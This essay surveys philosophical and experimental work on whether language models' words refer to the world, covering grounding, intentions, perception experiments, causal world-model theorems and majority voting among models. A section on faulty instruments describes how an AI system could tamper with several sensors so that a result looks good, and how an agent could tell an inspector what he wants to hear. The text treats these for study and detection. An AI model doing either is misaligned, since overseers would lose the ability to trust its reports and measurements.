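Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow their positive theory from philosophers who wanted to explain how brain states can be about anything. For an internal state to be about a thing, it must carry information about that thing and have the function of carrying that information.

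Smoke meets the first condition with respect to fire, because fires cause smoke and the two go together. But smoke cannot be mistaken. If someone sees smoke from a theatre's smoke machine and infers a fire, the error is the person's. A representation can be wrong, so a theory of representation has to say what counts as getting things right. This theory uses functions to do that. On the standard account, a heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, which is why there are still hearts. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges for the same kind of reason. When one of them fires and there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Philosophers call theories of this type *teleosemantic*. Learning, like natural selection, can give a state a function by preserving it because of what it does.

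Coelho Mollo and Millière then argue that language models can meet the first condition through text. People write about things they have seen, used and measured, so the patterns in their writing carry information about those things. Even word order can carry information, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. A model is connected to the world through other people, just as most of us are connected to uranium through teachers and books.

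They admit that the second condition is harder to meet. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success at that depends on text, regardless of what the world is like. Their main argument relies on post-training, when developers reward a model for accurate answers as well as plausible ones. Training then preserves an internal state that helps produce true answers about uranium because that state carries information about uranium. Carrying that information becomes the state's function, which it fails to perform when the answer is wrong. If such states also cause the model's outputs, the outputs inherit reference from them.

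More tentatively, they argue that predicting text could sometimes be enough. There are thousands of ways to write that a tank is leaking, and a network that tracks whether the tank in a story is leaking can predict them all more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its activations encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When researchers altered the activations to flip one piece, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

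Othello is a favourable case, however, because the moves the network reads completely determine the position on the board. A sentence about the Hill Road tank does not determine what is in the tank. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the argument from prediction probably works only in limited domains.

Their theory has the odd consequence that whether a model refers to anything depends partly on how its developers made it. Suppose a new model's random parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two models would give the same answers, but only the trained one would refer to anything, because the other has no history of selection. No test of the answers or inspection of the parameters could tell them apart.

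### What training selects for

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that post-training is too marginal to determine whether a language model's output means anything, because it isn't what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant to meaning, since a simple animal can have states that represent its surroundings while a complicated machine may have none.

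A more serious objection is that post-training may select for the wrong thing. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a model trained on prediction represents statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects it towards human *beliefs*, as expressed in text and ratings. In 1950, for example, expert raters would have rewarded the mistaken answer that humans have 48 chromosomes. A state that survived training because it produced "48" would have done what the training rewarded. For Coelho Mollo and Millière to count that state as misrepresenting the number of chromosomes, its function must be to track that number. It is hard to see what in the training history would favour that function over tracking what biologists believe.

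They can reply that developers also reward helpfulness, and whether advice helps depends on more than what people believe. If a user follows a model's instructions and her pump still leaks, she will probably give the advice a bad rating. The objection is weaker still when a reward depends on whether a program runs or a proof checker accepts a proof. But this reply would establish reference only for subjects where the facts affected training, and these may be fewer than the subjects a model can write about.

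Nobody has found a good way to test the selection claim directly. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose asking whether a mechanism inside a system contributes to success now, and whether training kept it for that contribution. The first question is easy enough to answer by switching the mechanism off. They tested an agent in a simple grid world and a set of pretrained word vectors, and found evidence that the mechanism contributed, but they could not certify why training had kept it. The Othello experiment has the same gap, because altering the activations shows what they do now, but their history still has to be inferred.

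### What changed in the 2026 version

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated their paper in April 2023, and the final version appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. The 2023 abstract singled out models trained on human feedback. The published abstract states the two conditions explicitly and argues more generally that language models can meet them. Both versions make the claim that surprised readers most, that a system needs neither images nor a body to refer to things.

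Having images or a body isn't enough for reference either, in their view. CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match photographs with captions, and nothing in that task clearly rewarded it for tracking the world beyond the match. In the robot system SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. Its developers did not train it further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's words referred to.

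In a Brains Blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the interesting cases are now systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which developers train on images, language and the robot's own movements together. This training preserves some internal states because they help the robot succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that models have "alien" contents, which track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. Such contents would make a model's claims harder to check. Its word "contaminated", for example, might track a property that overlaps with contamination in ordinary cases but differs from it in unusual ones.

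Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, pointed out that a PID controller, the kind of simple device that holds an oven at a set temperature, also has internal states that engineers tune to guide successful behaviour. He asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that there is little difference in reference, because they separate having states about the world from understanding it. Readers who find it absurd that an oven controller refers to temperature will think the theory's standard for reference is too low.

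### Does meaning need intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye set a much stricter requirement. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first claim with examples of ambiguous words. Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes that she means the equipment, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she has nevertheless said something false, because she meant the animal. Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman might be wearing the glasses, and they might belong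 to either. Only the speaker's intention seems able to determine who is wearing them and whose they are.

They then extend the point to all words. Marks have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages would interpret them differently. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean part of a car, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions she is following. It is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", even if she doesn't consciously think about conventions.

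In arguing against models, they point out that software splits text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to meaning, and that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language. They conclude that, since training only rewards predicting tokens, any intentions a model had would be intentions to predict tokens.

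The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes new vectors that depend on the surrounding words. This is how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, in Rhee's example, and it may well be in different internal states when it writes about the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still ask what makes one of these states a concept of the animal, since it might only register that words like "cave" and "wings" are nearby. That question is the vector grounding problem again. If Coelho Mollo and Millière have solved it, a model can have a state that represents the animal and leads it to write "bat", which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second claim therefore can't settle the grounding dispute, because it depends on the outcome.

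They also have to explain why people learn so much from meaningless outputs. They answer that we pretend the outputs have meaning. When a chatbot responds to a question about flying mammals with "a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", we read "bat" as the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. They call this *ersatz meaning*, and compare it to reading a sentence that an ant has accidentally traced in the sand. The comparison seems strained, because an ant's trail almost never spells out a useful answer. Models often do, and this must have something to do with the meaningful text they learned from.

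### Borrowed grounding

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using content that humans have already grounded.

Floridi and colleagues represent this with a diagram of two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions about the world. On the first, she consults documents that people have written and interprets them. On the second, she writes a prompt, a trained model turns it into output, and she interprets the output. Another arrow, for experience, leads from the person directly to the world. The model has no such arrow, so they conclude that its apparent competence with meaning derives from ours.

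The diagram is a useful reminder of how much a model depends on its sources, but it can't show that the output has no meaning of its own, because it assigns interpretation to the user from the start. Direct experience is also a demanding standard, since most people have never had direct experience of uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that models depend on humans for their connection to the world, but they distinguish how a representation came to have a meaning from whether it has one apart from what readers ascribe to it. A child who learns the word "uranium" from a teacher relies on the teacher for its reference, but can still use the word to say something about uranium. The two sides therefore disagree less about how models work than about whether a model, like the child, can itself refer to things using words it learned from humans.

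### Referring by deferring to others

Externalists can explain more directly how a model could refer. The friend in Mandelkern and Linzen's example could refer to Peano through the name's history of use, and a model is trained on words with such histories, not on form alone. In 2025 Steffen Koch developed a version of this argument for proper names and certain other terms. According to Rhee, Koch holds that a model's use of a name can inherit its reference through the training data, becoming another link in the chain that connects the name to its bearer.

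The standard objection comes from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. He held that a person who picks up a name must *intend* to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that any such intention must be very slight, since few speakers could describe it. Perhaps it is only an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They know of no clear argument that a model has such an intention or that it couldn't have one.

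Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that this would not be enough, because belonging to a community doesn't select between two meanings that the community gives the same word. Deferring to an earlier speaker can settle the meaning when someone merely passes on a report. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat, her word means whatever the first speaker meant. But a model often composes new sentences, and for those it has no first speaker to defer to.

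In 2021, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed an account of reference that does not require intentions. In their view, a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it associates with a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name "Muhammad". If most of the training text containing the name is about a famous boxer, then on this view a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. The example works against a theory that assigns one referent to each name. It has less force if the model keeps separate information about separate people, as it must to some extent to answer questions about them.

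Rhee accepts that reference can pass through text but thinks the externalist account explains too little. A chain that leads from the word "Paris" back to the city doesn't explain how a model distinguishes the French city from the Texan one, or how it stays on the same subject from one sentence to the next. Rhee relies on such abilities, including accepting corrections, to judge that other people are referring to Paris, and suggests that models may have a derivative form of reference that consists in similar patterns of use. Observers can test for those patterns, which is an advantage of this view. The proposal may be more an account of how we recognise that someone is referring to Paris than a rival theory of what makes the word refer to the city.

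Deference is most convincing for names and for words like "uranium", where human speakers also rely on experts. It explains much less about "she", "tall" or "the tank", whose reference changes from one use to the next.

### Reference without truth

A sentence must be about something to be true or false of it, but reference doesn't make a sentence true. The sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is false because "Peano" refers to Peano. If the name meant "whoever proved it", the sentence could hardly be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière say much the same about internal states. A state whose function is to track a fact can fail to track it, so a model can refer successfully and still hallucinate. Proof that a model's words refer to chlorine and bacteria would therefore give the waterworks operator no reason to believe its report about her tank.

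Reference can also fail for ordinary reasons unrelated to the philosophy of AI, as when a model attributes a clean certificate to an inspector who does not exist. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a sentence containing a name that refers to nothing is false or neither true nor false. A checking program that labels the claim "unsupported" would hide the more useful finding that there is no such inspector, and so nothing he signed can be relevant.

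If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's outputs are not testimony, because the model has asserted nothing. The operator could still learn from them in the way she learns from her chlorine meter, which she trusts because its readings have agreed with the laboratory's.

The dispute matters most when an output is ambiguous. The operator looks after two tanks, and the model reports that "the tank" is contaminated. If the model has an internal state that represents one particular tank, there is a fact about which tank the output refers to, and researchers might be able to find it in the activations. If the model's outputs have only the meaning that readers give them, there is no such fact. Floridi and colleagues' benchmark is what a well-informed person could draw from reliable content. It gives a cautious rule for ambiguous prompts that works on either view. If several situations would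 lead people to type the same prompt, a safe answer contains only conclusions that meet the benchmark in every one of them. That may leave very little to tell an operator who asks whether "the tank" is clean, so she should name the tank in her question.

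## Do perception and action tie a model's representations to the world?

Even if text is enough for a model's words to refer to things, perception and action may still affect how accurately the model represents them. A model trained on pictures of tanks might represent tanks more accurately than one trained only on descriptions, and training a model to act could remove beliefs that lead to failure. There are relevant experiments on perception and a relevant theorem about action.

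### How much text can teach about the senses

People born blind can learn a lot about colour from language. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite studies in which people born blind respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. But blind people can still touch and smell things, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from language. A model trained only on text has no senses, and Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, value such models as a way to separate the influence of language from that of the senses. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Abdou and colleagues showed in 2021 that models can recover aspects of human colour perception (roughly, which colours look alike) from text alone.

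Xu and colleagues tested a much wider range of concepts. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words, using instructions matched to those psychologists had given more than 4,000 people. Seven of the 18 questions were about general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Six were about how strongly people experience a thing through a particular sense, and five were about movements of a particular body part. A flower, for example, should score high for smell and low for the torso.

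For each model and question, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less well than people agree with one another. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. Gemini had also learned from images but had no such results in either category. As a group, the models with visual training were closer to people on questions related to vision, and the benefit seemed to extend to touch. But the study compared different models, not the same model with and without images, so other differences in training may have contributed.

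A follow-up study suggests that part of the gap has little to do with missing senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images but whose ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 words, without adding a camera or any other sensor. They then measured how far apart each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in people's. On this measure, "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. With this training, the correlation between the two sets of distances rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

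Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. However, a version trained on questions and answers instead of ratings did no better than the original on 5 of the 11 senses and body parts. The original model may have had much of the information without being able to express it on the scale. *The Grounding Gap* gives this idea some support. It found a large gap between people and 21 models in the properties they listed for abstract concepts, but also features related to the senses and to social life inside Google's Gemma models.

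These studies measure agreement with people. That is appropriate for studying how people experience flowers, but it is weak evidence of contact with the world. A chlorine meter cannot rate words, yet it has closer contact with chlorine than any of these models does. The ratings that improved GPT-4o-mini were also testimony, given by people who had smelled the flowers.

### Reporting what is not in the picture

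Adding a camera to a model creates a new kind of report to check. In a vision-language model, an encoder turns an image into vectors, which a language model processes along with the text of the prompt. The model produces the sentence "I see a pizza" from the resulting activations, whatever caused them.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested this with *concept injection*, which means adding a known pattern for a concept such as "dog" to a model's activations. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" separate from the image. Then they showed it a plain grey image and asked what it saw, whether they had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

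Their main model, Gemma-3-27B, reported seeing the injected concept in 23% of trials. The rate rose to 51% when the researchers doubled the pattern's strength and fell to zero when they halved it. They added these patterns while the model was writing its answer. When they instead added visual patterns at the positions that carry the image, the model reported seeing the concept in up to 62% of trials and almost never reported an injection. With random patterns at the same positions, the model reported an injected thought in up to 46% of trials but did not report seeing the concept. It could apparently detect a disturbance in its visual processing, unless the disturbance resembled an object.

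The same thing happened when the prompts didn't mention thoughts. The researchers asked for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs and injected the visual pattern for an object that was not there. The object appeared in 87% of the captions, compared with none without an injection. One caption described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. But when the researchers asked directly whether the object was in the image, the model answered yes for at most 19% of the photographs, compared with 7% without an injection. So for most of the photographs, the caption included the object but the answer to the direct question was no. Comparing the two could reveal some of these errors, but someone would still have to look at the photograph to know which was right.

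The reverse confusion also occurred. With a differently worded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects. It usually named something associated with the object, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

How often this happens depends on the model. In the test with the grey image, LLaVA-1.5-7B reported seeing the injected concept in 49% of trials, but the other four models did so in 2% or fewer. The captioning results come from Gemma alone. The experiment shows that a model can give a fluent, specific description of something that didn't come from the image, so if the waterworks operator's system reports a crack on its camera feed, she should check the feed herself. Injection is artificial, though, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary visual hallucinations arise in the same way.

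### Learning words from pictures

A system may also perceive something correctly and attach the wrong word to it. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) studied how simple programs learn words from images. DINOv2, an image model that Vera left unchanged, turned each picture into a vector. The programs then learned to name frogs, horses and ships with nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". The simplest program averaged the vectors of the example pictures for each word and gave each new picture the word with the closest average. With five examples per word, it named 59 of 60 new pictures correctly, and with ten it named them all correctly.

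Vera then tried to make the programs fail. Replacing the vectors with random numbers lowered accuracy to 30%, about what guessing among three words would give. In another control, Vera paired pictures of each kind of thing with vectors of a different kind, and accuracy fell to zero. The program had learned three clear categories but consistently used each word for the wrong one.

Vera ran this control on naming and retrieving pictures but did not test group agreement under it. If several programs learned from the same shuffled pictures, they would presumably make the same exchange and agree perfectly. Agreement would also be empty if every program called every picture "slithy". To detect this, Vera's experiments with groups measure how much a label reveals about which picture it belongs to, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows what the measures would be for three unanimous groups looking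 at equal numbers of frogs, horses and ships.

| What the group does | Pictures with a unanimous label | Information in the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the words as taught | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Calls everything "slithy" | 100% | 0 | 33% |
| Exchanges the three words | 100% | 1 | 0% |

The information measure detects the group with only one word, but it can't distinguish the group that swapped its words from the group that learned them correctly. To tell those two apart, someone has to compare the labels with a key fixed beforehand.

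Agreement helps to determine what a name means. If everyone called ships "slithy", then "slithy" would mean ship, so the programs were wrong only relative to what Vera set out to teach. But once the words have a meaning, agreement can't make a sentence true.

In the group experiment, the programs learned from different example pictures. Even without feedback from one another, they were unanimous on 93% of pictures, and their consensus was right 98% of the time. Feedback raised these figures to 98% and 100%. Vera attributes most of the agreement to DINOv2, which all the programs shared.

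That shared vision also limited what the programs could learn, since programs like these can connect words to the world only through the distinctions their image model makes. In a separate test, they averaged 94% on words for a single category but only 53% on words that covered two categories with very different vectors. Another test used pairs drawn from 100 categories and compared their visual similarity, as measured by DINOv2, with how closely related they were in meaning. Accuracy was 88% for pairs that looked similar but were unrelated, and 82% for pairs that were related but looked different. The difference is modest, but relatedness in meaning had no detectable effect once Vera accounted for appearance.

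### What an agent must know to keep succeeding

None of these systems had to use what it saw to make decisions with good or bad outcomes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which decides well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others and how strongly, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of an intervention. Deciding well means having low *regret*, the difference between the agent's expected result and the best expected result it could have achieved.

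The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the facts that determine how good the decision is. Diagnosing a disease fits this description, but treating it does not.
- No single way of deciding is best in every possible environment.
- The agent has low regret after any intervention that sets or shifts the value of a variable, and after any random mixture of such interventions. It knows which intervention or mixture applies, but gets no chance to retrain.
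- The list of variables includes all their common causes, and each variable has a finite number of possible values.

Even then, the result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require the probabilities and payoffs to match in exactly the wrong way.

Suppose an agent at the waterworks decides each morning whether to close a tank. Closing it causes a loss of 1 unit. Leaving it open causes a loss of 4 units if the water contains bacteria and no loss otherwise, so the agent should close the tank whenever the probability of bacteria is above 1/4. According to the records, the inlet pipe is cracked on 10% of mornings. Bacteria are present on half of those mornings and on 10% of the others, or 14% of mornings overall. The agent can't tell from these figures whether cracks let bacteria in or bacteria corrode the pipe.

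Now an engineer drills a hole in the pipe and tells the agent. If cracks let bacteria in, the probability of contamination rises to 50% and the agent should close the tank. If bacteria cause the cracks, the probability is still 14% and the tank should stay open. An agent that has the direction of causation wrong will make the wrong decision, however well it has memorised the records.

We can also recover the probability itself from the agent's decisions. Suppose that after drilling the hole, the engineer leaves the tank alone with probability *q* and otherwise sterilises it. The agent knows *q* but not what the engineer did. If *p* is the probability that a cracked pipe leads to bacteria, the probability of contamination is *qp*. A perfect agent starts closing the tank when *qp* reaches 1/4, so if we see it switch at *q* = 1/2, *p* must be 1/2. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch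 anywhere between *q* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.55, so we can conclude only that *p* is between about 0.45 and 0.56. If the pipe is intact, bacteria are too rare for the agent ever to switch, so the engineer can sometimes contaminate the tank deliberately instead of sterilising it. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like these for every relevant variable to reconstruct the whole causal model.

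The theorem is a strong argument that success can tie a system to the facts, but it assumes more about an agent than current tests can establish. Good results on a few thousand tasks don't show that an agent would cope with every intervention. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer interventions to have learned less complete models.

Surprisingly, the theorem does not require the agent to act on the world in the ordinary sense, and its first assumption even rules out many actions. A later paper covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue sequences of up to *n* goals and fall short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ. They show how to estimate, from the agent's choices, the probability *P* that an action leads to a given result. The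 error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent handles 51 goals in a row at least half as reliably as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.14 when *P* is 0.5. When *P* is 0.01, the bound is 0.028, nearly three times *P*, so the agent could be completely wrong about rare accidents. An agent that pursues only immediate results may not have a model that anyone could recover from its choices. The proof also assumes that the agent observes its environment fully and can always return to any earlier state. Neither assumption holds for a waterworks with hidden bacteria and pipes that burst.

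Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that affect how well the agent does. Suppose bacteria give the water an odd taste, but taste doesn't affect the costs. The agent can then make perfect decisions about closing the tank without knowing anything about taste, so its answers about taste could be worthless.

Having the right model also doesn't make an agent's reports honest. The agent could close the tank on exactly the right mornings and still tell the inspector whatever the inspector wants to hear. Friedl and colleagues use a similar definition of a capable agent, and prove that training that selects only for capability in this sense cannot guarantee honesty. We learned what the waterworks agent knew by watching its decisions, without relying on its reports.

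### When the instrument is wrong

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed. Real sensors often fail without anyone noticing, and then the agent and the people checking it may rely on the same bad reading.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather using reports from one station. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If developers score the system's answers against the station's reports, "no wind" will keep getting full marks. If they compare its answers with observations from another station, a capable system that has information about the fault will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. The second station lets developers reward the system for reporting the actual wind rather than the gauge's reading.

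Extra sensors work well against accidental faults as long as they fail independently, but they may not fail independently if the system being checked can influence them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes the danger that an AI system will manipulate several measurements to make a result look good. Suppose a system controls a tank's chlorine supply and its training rewards high readings. It could release a little chlorine next to each sensor, so that all the sensors work correctly and agree while the rest of the tank goes untreated.

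The benchmark has four text datasets for testing whether researchers can detect such cases. All the measurements indicate success, and the task is to determine whether the success was real or the result of tampering. Researchers can learn from a set of trusted examples, in which people understand the actions well enough to avoid tampering. They must then apply what they learned to examples in which tampering sometimes occurred, but nobody knows which ones. But a method can do perfectly on the trusted examples just by predicting the measurements, because the measurements in those examples are always right.

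A simpler option is for the operator to take water from a random part of the tank, at a time the system cannot predict, and send it to the laboratory. The laboratory must test its own instruments against known samples. Each of these checks is useful only if whatever spoiled the original reading cannot also spoil the check. If the laboratory's samples came from the system's own sampling tap, right next to a sensor, the laboratory would confirm the false reading.

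## When several AI systems agree, are they right?

A second opinion can fail in the same way as a second water sample. If the waterworks operator shows her sensor log to five AI models and all five report contamination, their agreement is good evidence only if something that misled one model would probably not mislead the others. Developers often ask for many opinions anyway, because extra answers cost little. They may ask one model the same question 25 times and keep the most common answer, or have a panel of models grade another model's work. The theory of when this should help is much older than language models.

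### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group of judges voting on a question with two possible answers. Suppose each judge is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent. By Condorcet's theorem, as the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below one half.

With five judges, the majority is right when at least three of them are. If each is right 70% of the time, the probability of that is

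10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three or exactly four judges can be right. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.317, so the majority is right less often than any single judge, and adding judges widens the gap.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 83.7% | 98.3% |
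| 40% of the time | 31.7% | 15.4% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote even if most judges get it wrong. Suppose there are four options and each judge picks the right one 40% of the time. In a large group, the right answer will usually win if the errors spread evenly, because each wrong option gets only 20% of the votes. But if more than two thirds of the errors fall on one wrong option, that option gets more than 40% and wins. The result therefore depends on how often the judges make the same mistake, as well as how often they are wrong.

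### What correlation costs

We can estimate how much information a group loses when its members err together. The average of *n* independent votes has 1/*n* of the variance of a single vote. If every pair of votes has a correlation of *r*, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the judges are always right or wrong together, the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of a single vote's. This is the variance we would get from

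*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With 25 judges and a correlation of 0.35, the effective number is 25/9.4, or about 2.7. Adding more judges hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2.9 here.

The formula describes how well a group averages out noise, but it is not enough to determine how often the majority is right. For example, 25 judges might each be right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.35. If they all copy one judge on 35% of questions and vote independently on the rest, their majority is right 88% of the time. If they never copy, but some questions are misleading, each judge might be right about 84% of the time on four questions in five and only about 16% of the time on the fifth. The majority is then right 80% of the time, and adding more judges would not improve this, because a larger group is even more likely to get the misleading questions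 wrong.

Condorcet's condition has to hold for the question at hand, and good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. A model that is right about most water tanks may still be wrong about an unusual one, and so may every other model that learned from the same textbooks.

### When a minority knows better

A majority vote ignores the possibility that a few voters know something the rest do not. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method for finding such voters, called the *Surprisingly Popular* rule. The organiser asks everyone for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

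*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan et al., 2026) gives an example. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80% say yes, and they expect 95% of others to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people get this wrong, so they expect 80% to say yes. On average, people predict that 92% will say yes (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%). Only 80% do, so "no" is more popular than predicted (20% against 8%). The rule therefore picks "no", which is correct, even though most people said yes.

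This works only if the people who know the answer also know that others don't. If those who know assumed that almost everyone had learned the capital at school and predicted 10% for "yes", the average prediction would fall to 78%, and the rule would pick Philadelphia. The proof that the rule finds the truth also assumes that people answer honestly and predict one another's answers without bias. Suppose 10% of people say that the Moon landings were faked and correctly predict that 90% will disagree, while the other 90% expect only 3% to say so. The average prediction for "faked" is then 3.7%. The actual figure is 10%, so the rule picks "faked", even though the people who gave that answer are right only about how common their view is.

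A related family of methods, called *peer prediction*, uses other people's answers to reward honesty when nobody can check the facts. Suppose two inspectors, Ana and Ben, each test a tank that is contaminated half the time, and each test is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If Ana's test is positive, the probability that Ben's is also positive is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If hers is negative, the probability is 32%. The organiser turns Ana's report into a forecast of Ben's and scores it by its squared error, called the Brier score, where lower is better. If Ben is honest, Ana's expected score is 0.22 if she is honest and 0.35 if she lies, so she should report what her test showed.

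But if both inspectors leave their test kits in the van and always report clean water, each scores 0.10, which is better than two honest inspectors can expect. Researchers have designed versions that reduce the gain from this kind of collusion, but when scores depend only on reports, two inspectors who saw the same misleading reading can score as well as two who saw the same contamination.

### Polling five language models

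Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether rules like these make language models more accurate when there is no other way to check the answers. They used five open models from three families, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, two GPT-oss models and two Qwen models. They asked each model every question 25 times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They then pooled all five models' answers at the higher temperature, which gave 125 votes per question.

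Every question had two possible answers and came from one of four sets. BoolQ has factual questions, and Com2Sense has questions about whether an everyday scenario makes sense. For Predict-the-Future, the researchers collected questions about events after the models' training data ended. They used 100 questions from each of these three sets and 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts.

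They compared five rules for choosing an answer:

- take the majority vote;
- take the answer that came with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model predicted it would be;
- apply the Surprisingly Popular rule.

None of them was consistently better than asking once. The table shows the results of majority voting among each model's own answers at the higher temperature. Each cell gives the average accuracy of a single answer, followed by the accuracy of the majority answer.

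| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27% → 29% | 61% → 61% | not reported | 53% → 54% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10% → 12% | 74% → 80% | 63% → 39% | 50% → 49% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12% → 9% | 80% → 80% | 65% → 41% | 49% → 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% → 25% | 75% → 77% | 52% → 28% | 50% → 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% → 20% | 70% → 70% | 76% → 77% | 52% → 52% |

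Voting helped GPT-oss-20B on BoolQ and made little difference in most other cases. The three large falls on Com2Sense were all between 23 and 24 points, although the models' own accuracy differed by up to 13 points. Falls this similar may reflect a quirk in the scoring more than an effect of voting.

The models did far worse than a coin toss on Humanity's Last Exam. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reversed the Surprisingly Popular rule and picked the answer that was less popular than predicted, they got 80% of the questions right. (In an appendix they write that the ordinary rule yields large gains on this exam, but their own results contradict this.) They did not propose the reversed rule as a method, since it did no better than chance on the other questions. Greater popularity than predicted can therefore be evidence for an answer on one set of questions and against it on another, and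 a user without the answers cannot know which kind of set she has.

The exam is an extreme case, however, because its makers selected questions that leading models had failed. On a yes/no question that models reliably get wrong, the majority answer will almost always be wrong. We can therefore infer little from the result about how often models agree on errors in ordinary use. It is still striking that the five models in this study made the same errors, because the makers used different models to select the questions.

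The researchers also gave the models questions with no answer, to find out whether models agree only because they have learned the same facts and misconceptions. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told the models to choose A, B, C or D after reading each one. Some pairs still agreed more than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35. This statistic, Cohen's kappa, already accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so something about the particular strings pushed both models towards the same choice. Because 0.35 was the highest figure for any pair, the effective number of 2.7 judges above would be too low for the whole group. The test also measures how models guess when a question has no answer, which may differ from how they make mistakes about chlorine.

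Mathematics problems provide more direct evidence, because an answer can be any number and two models are unlikely to give the same wrong one by chance. When several models got a problem in the MATH benchmark wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Raising the temperature changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

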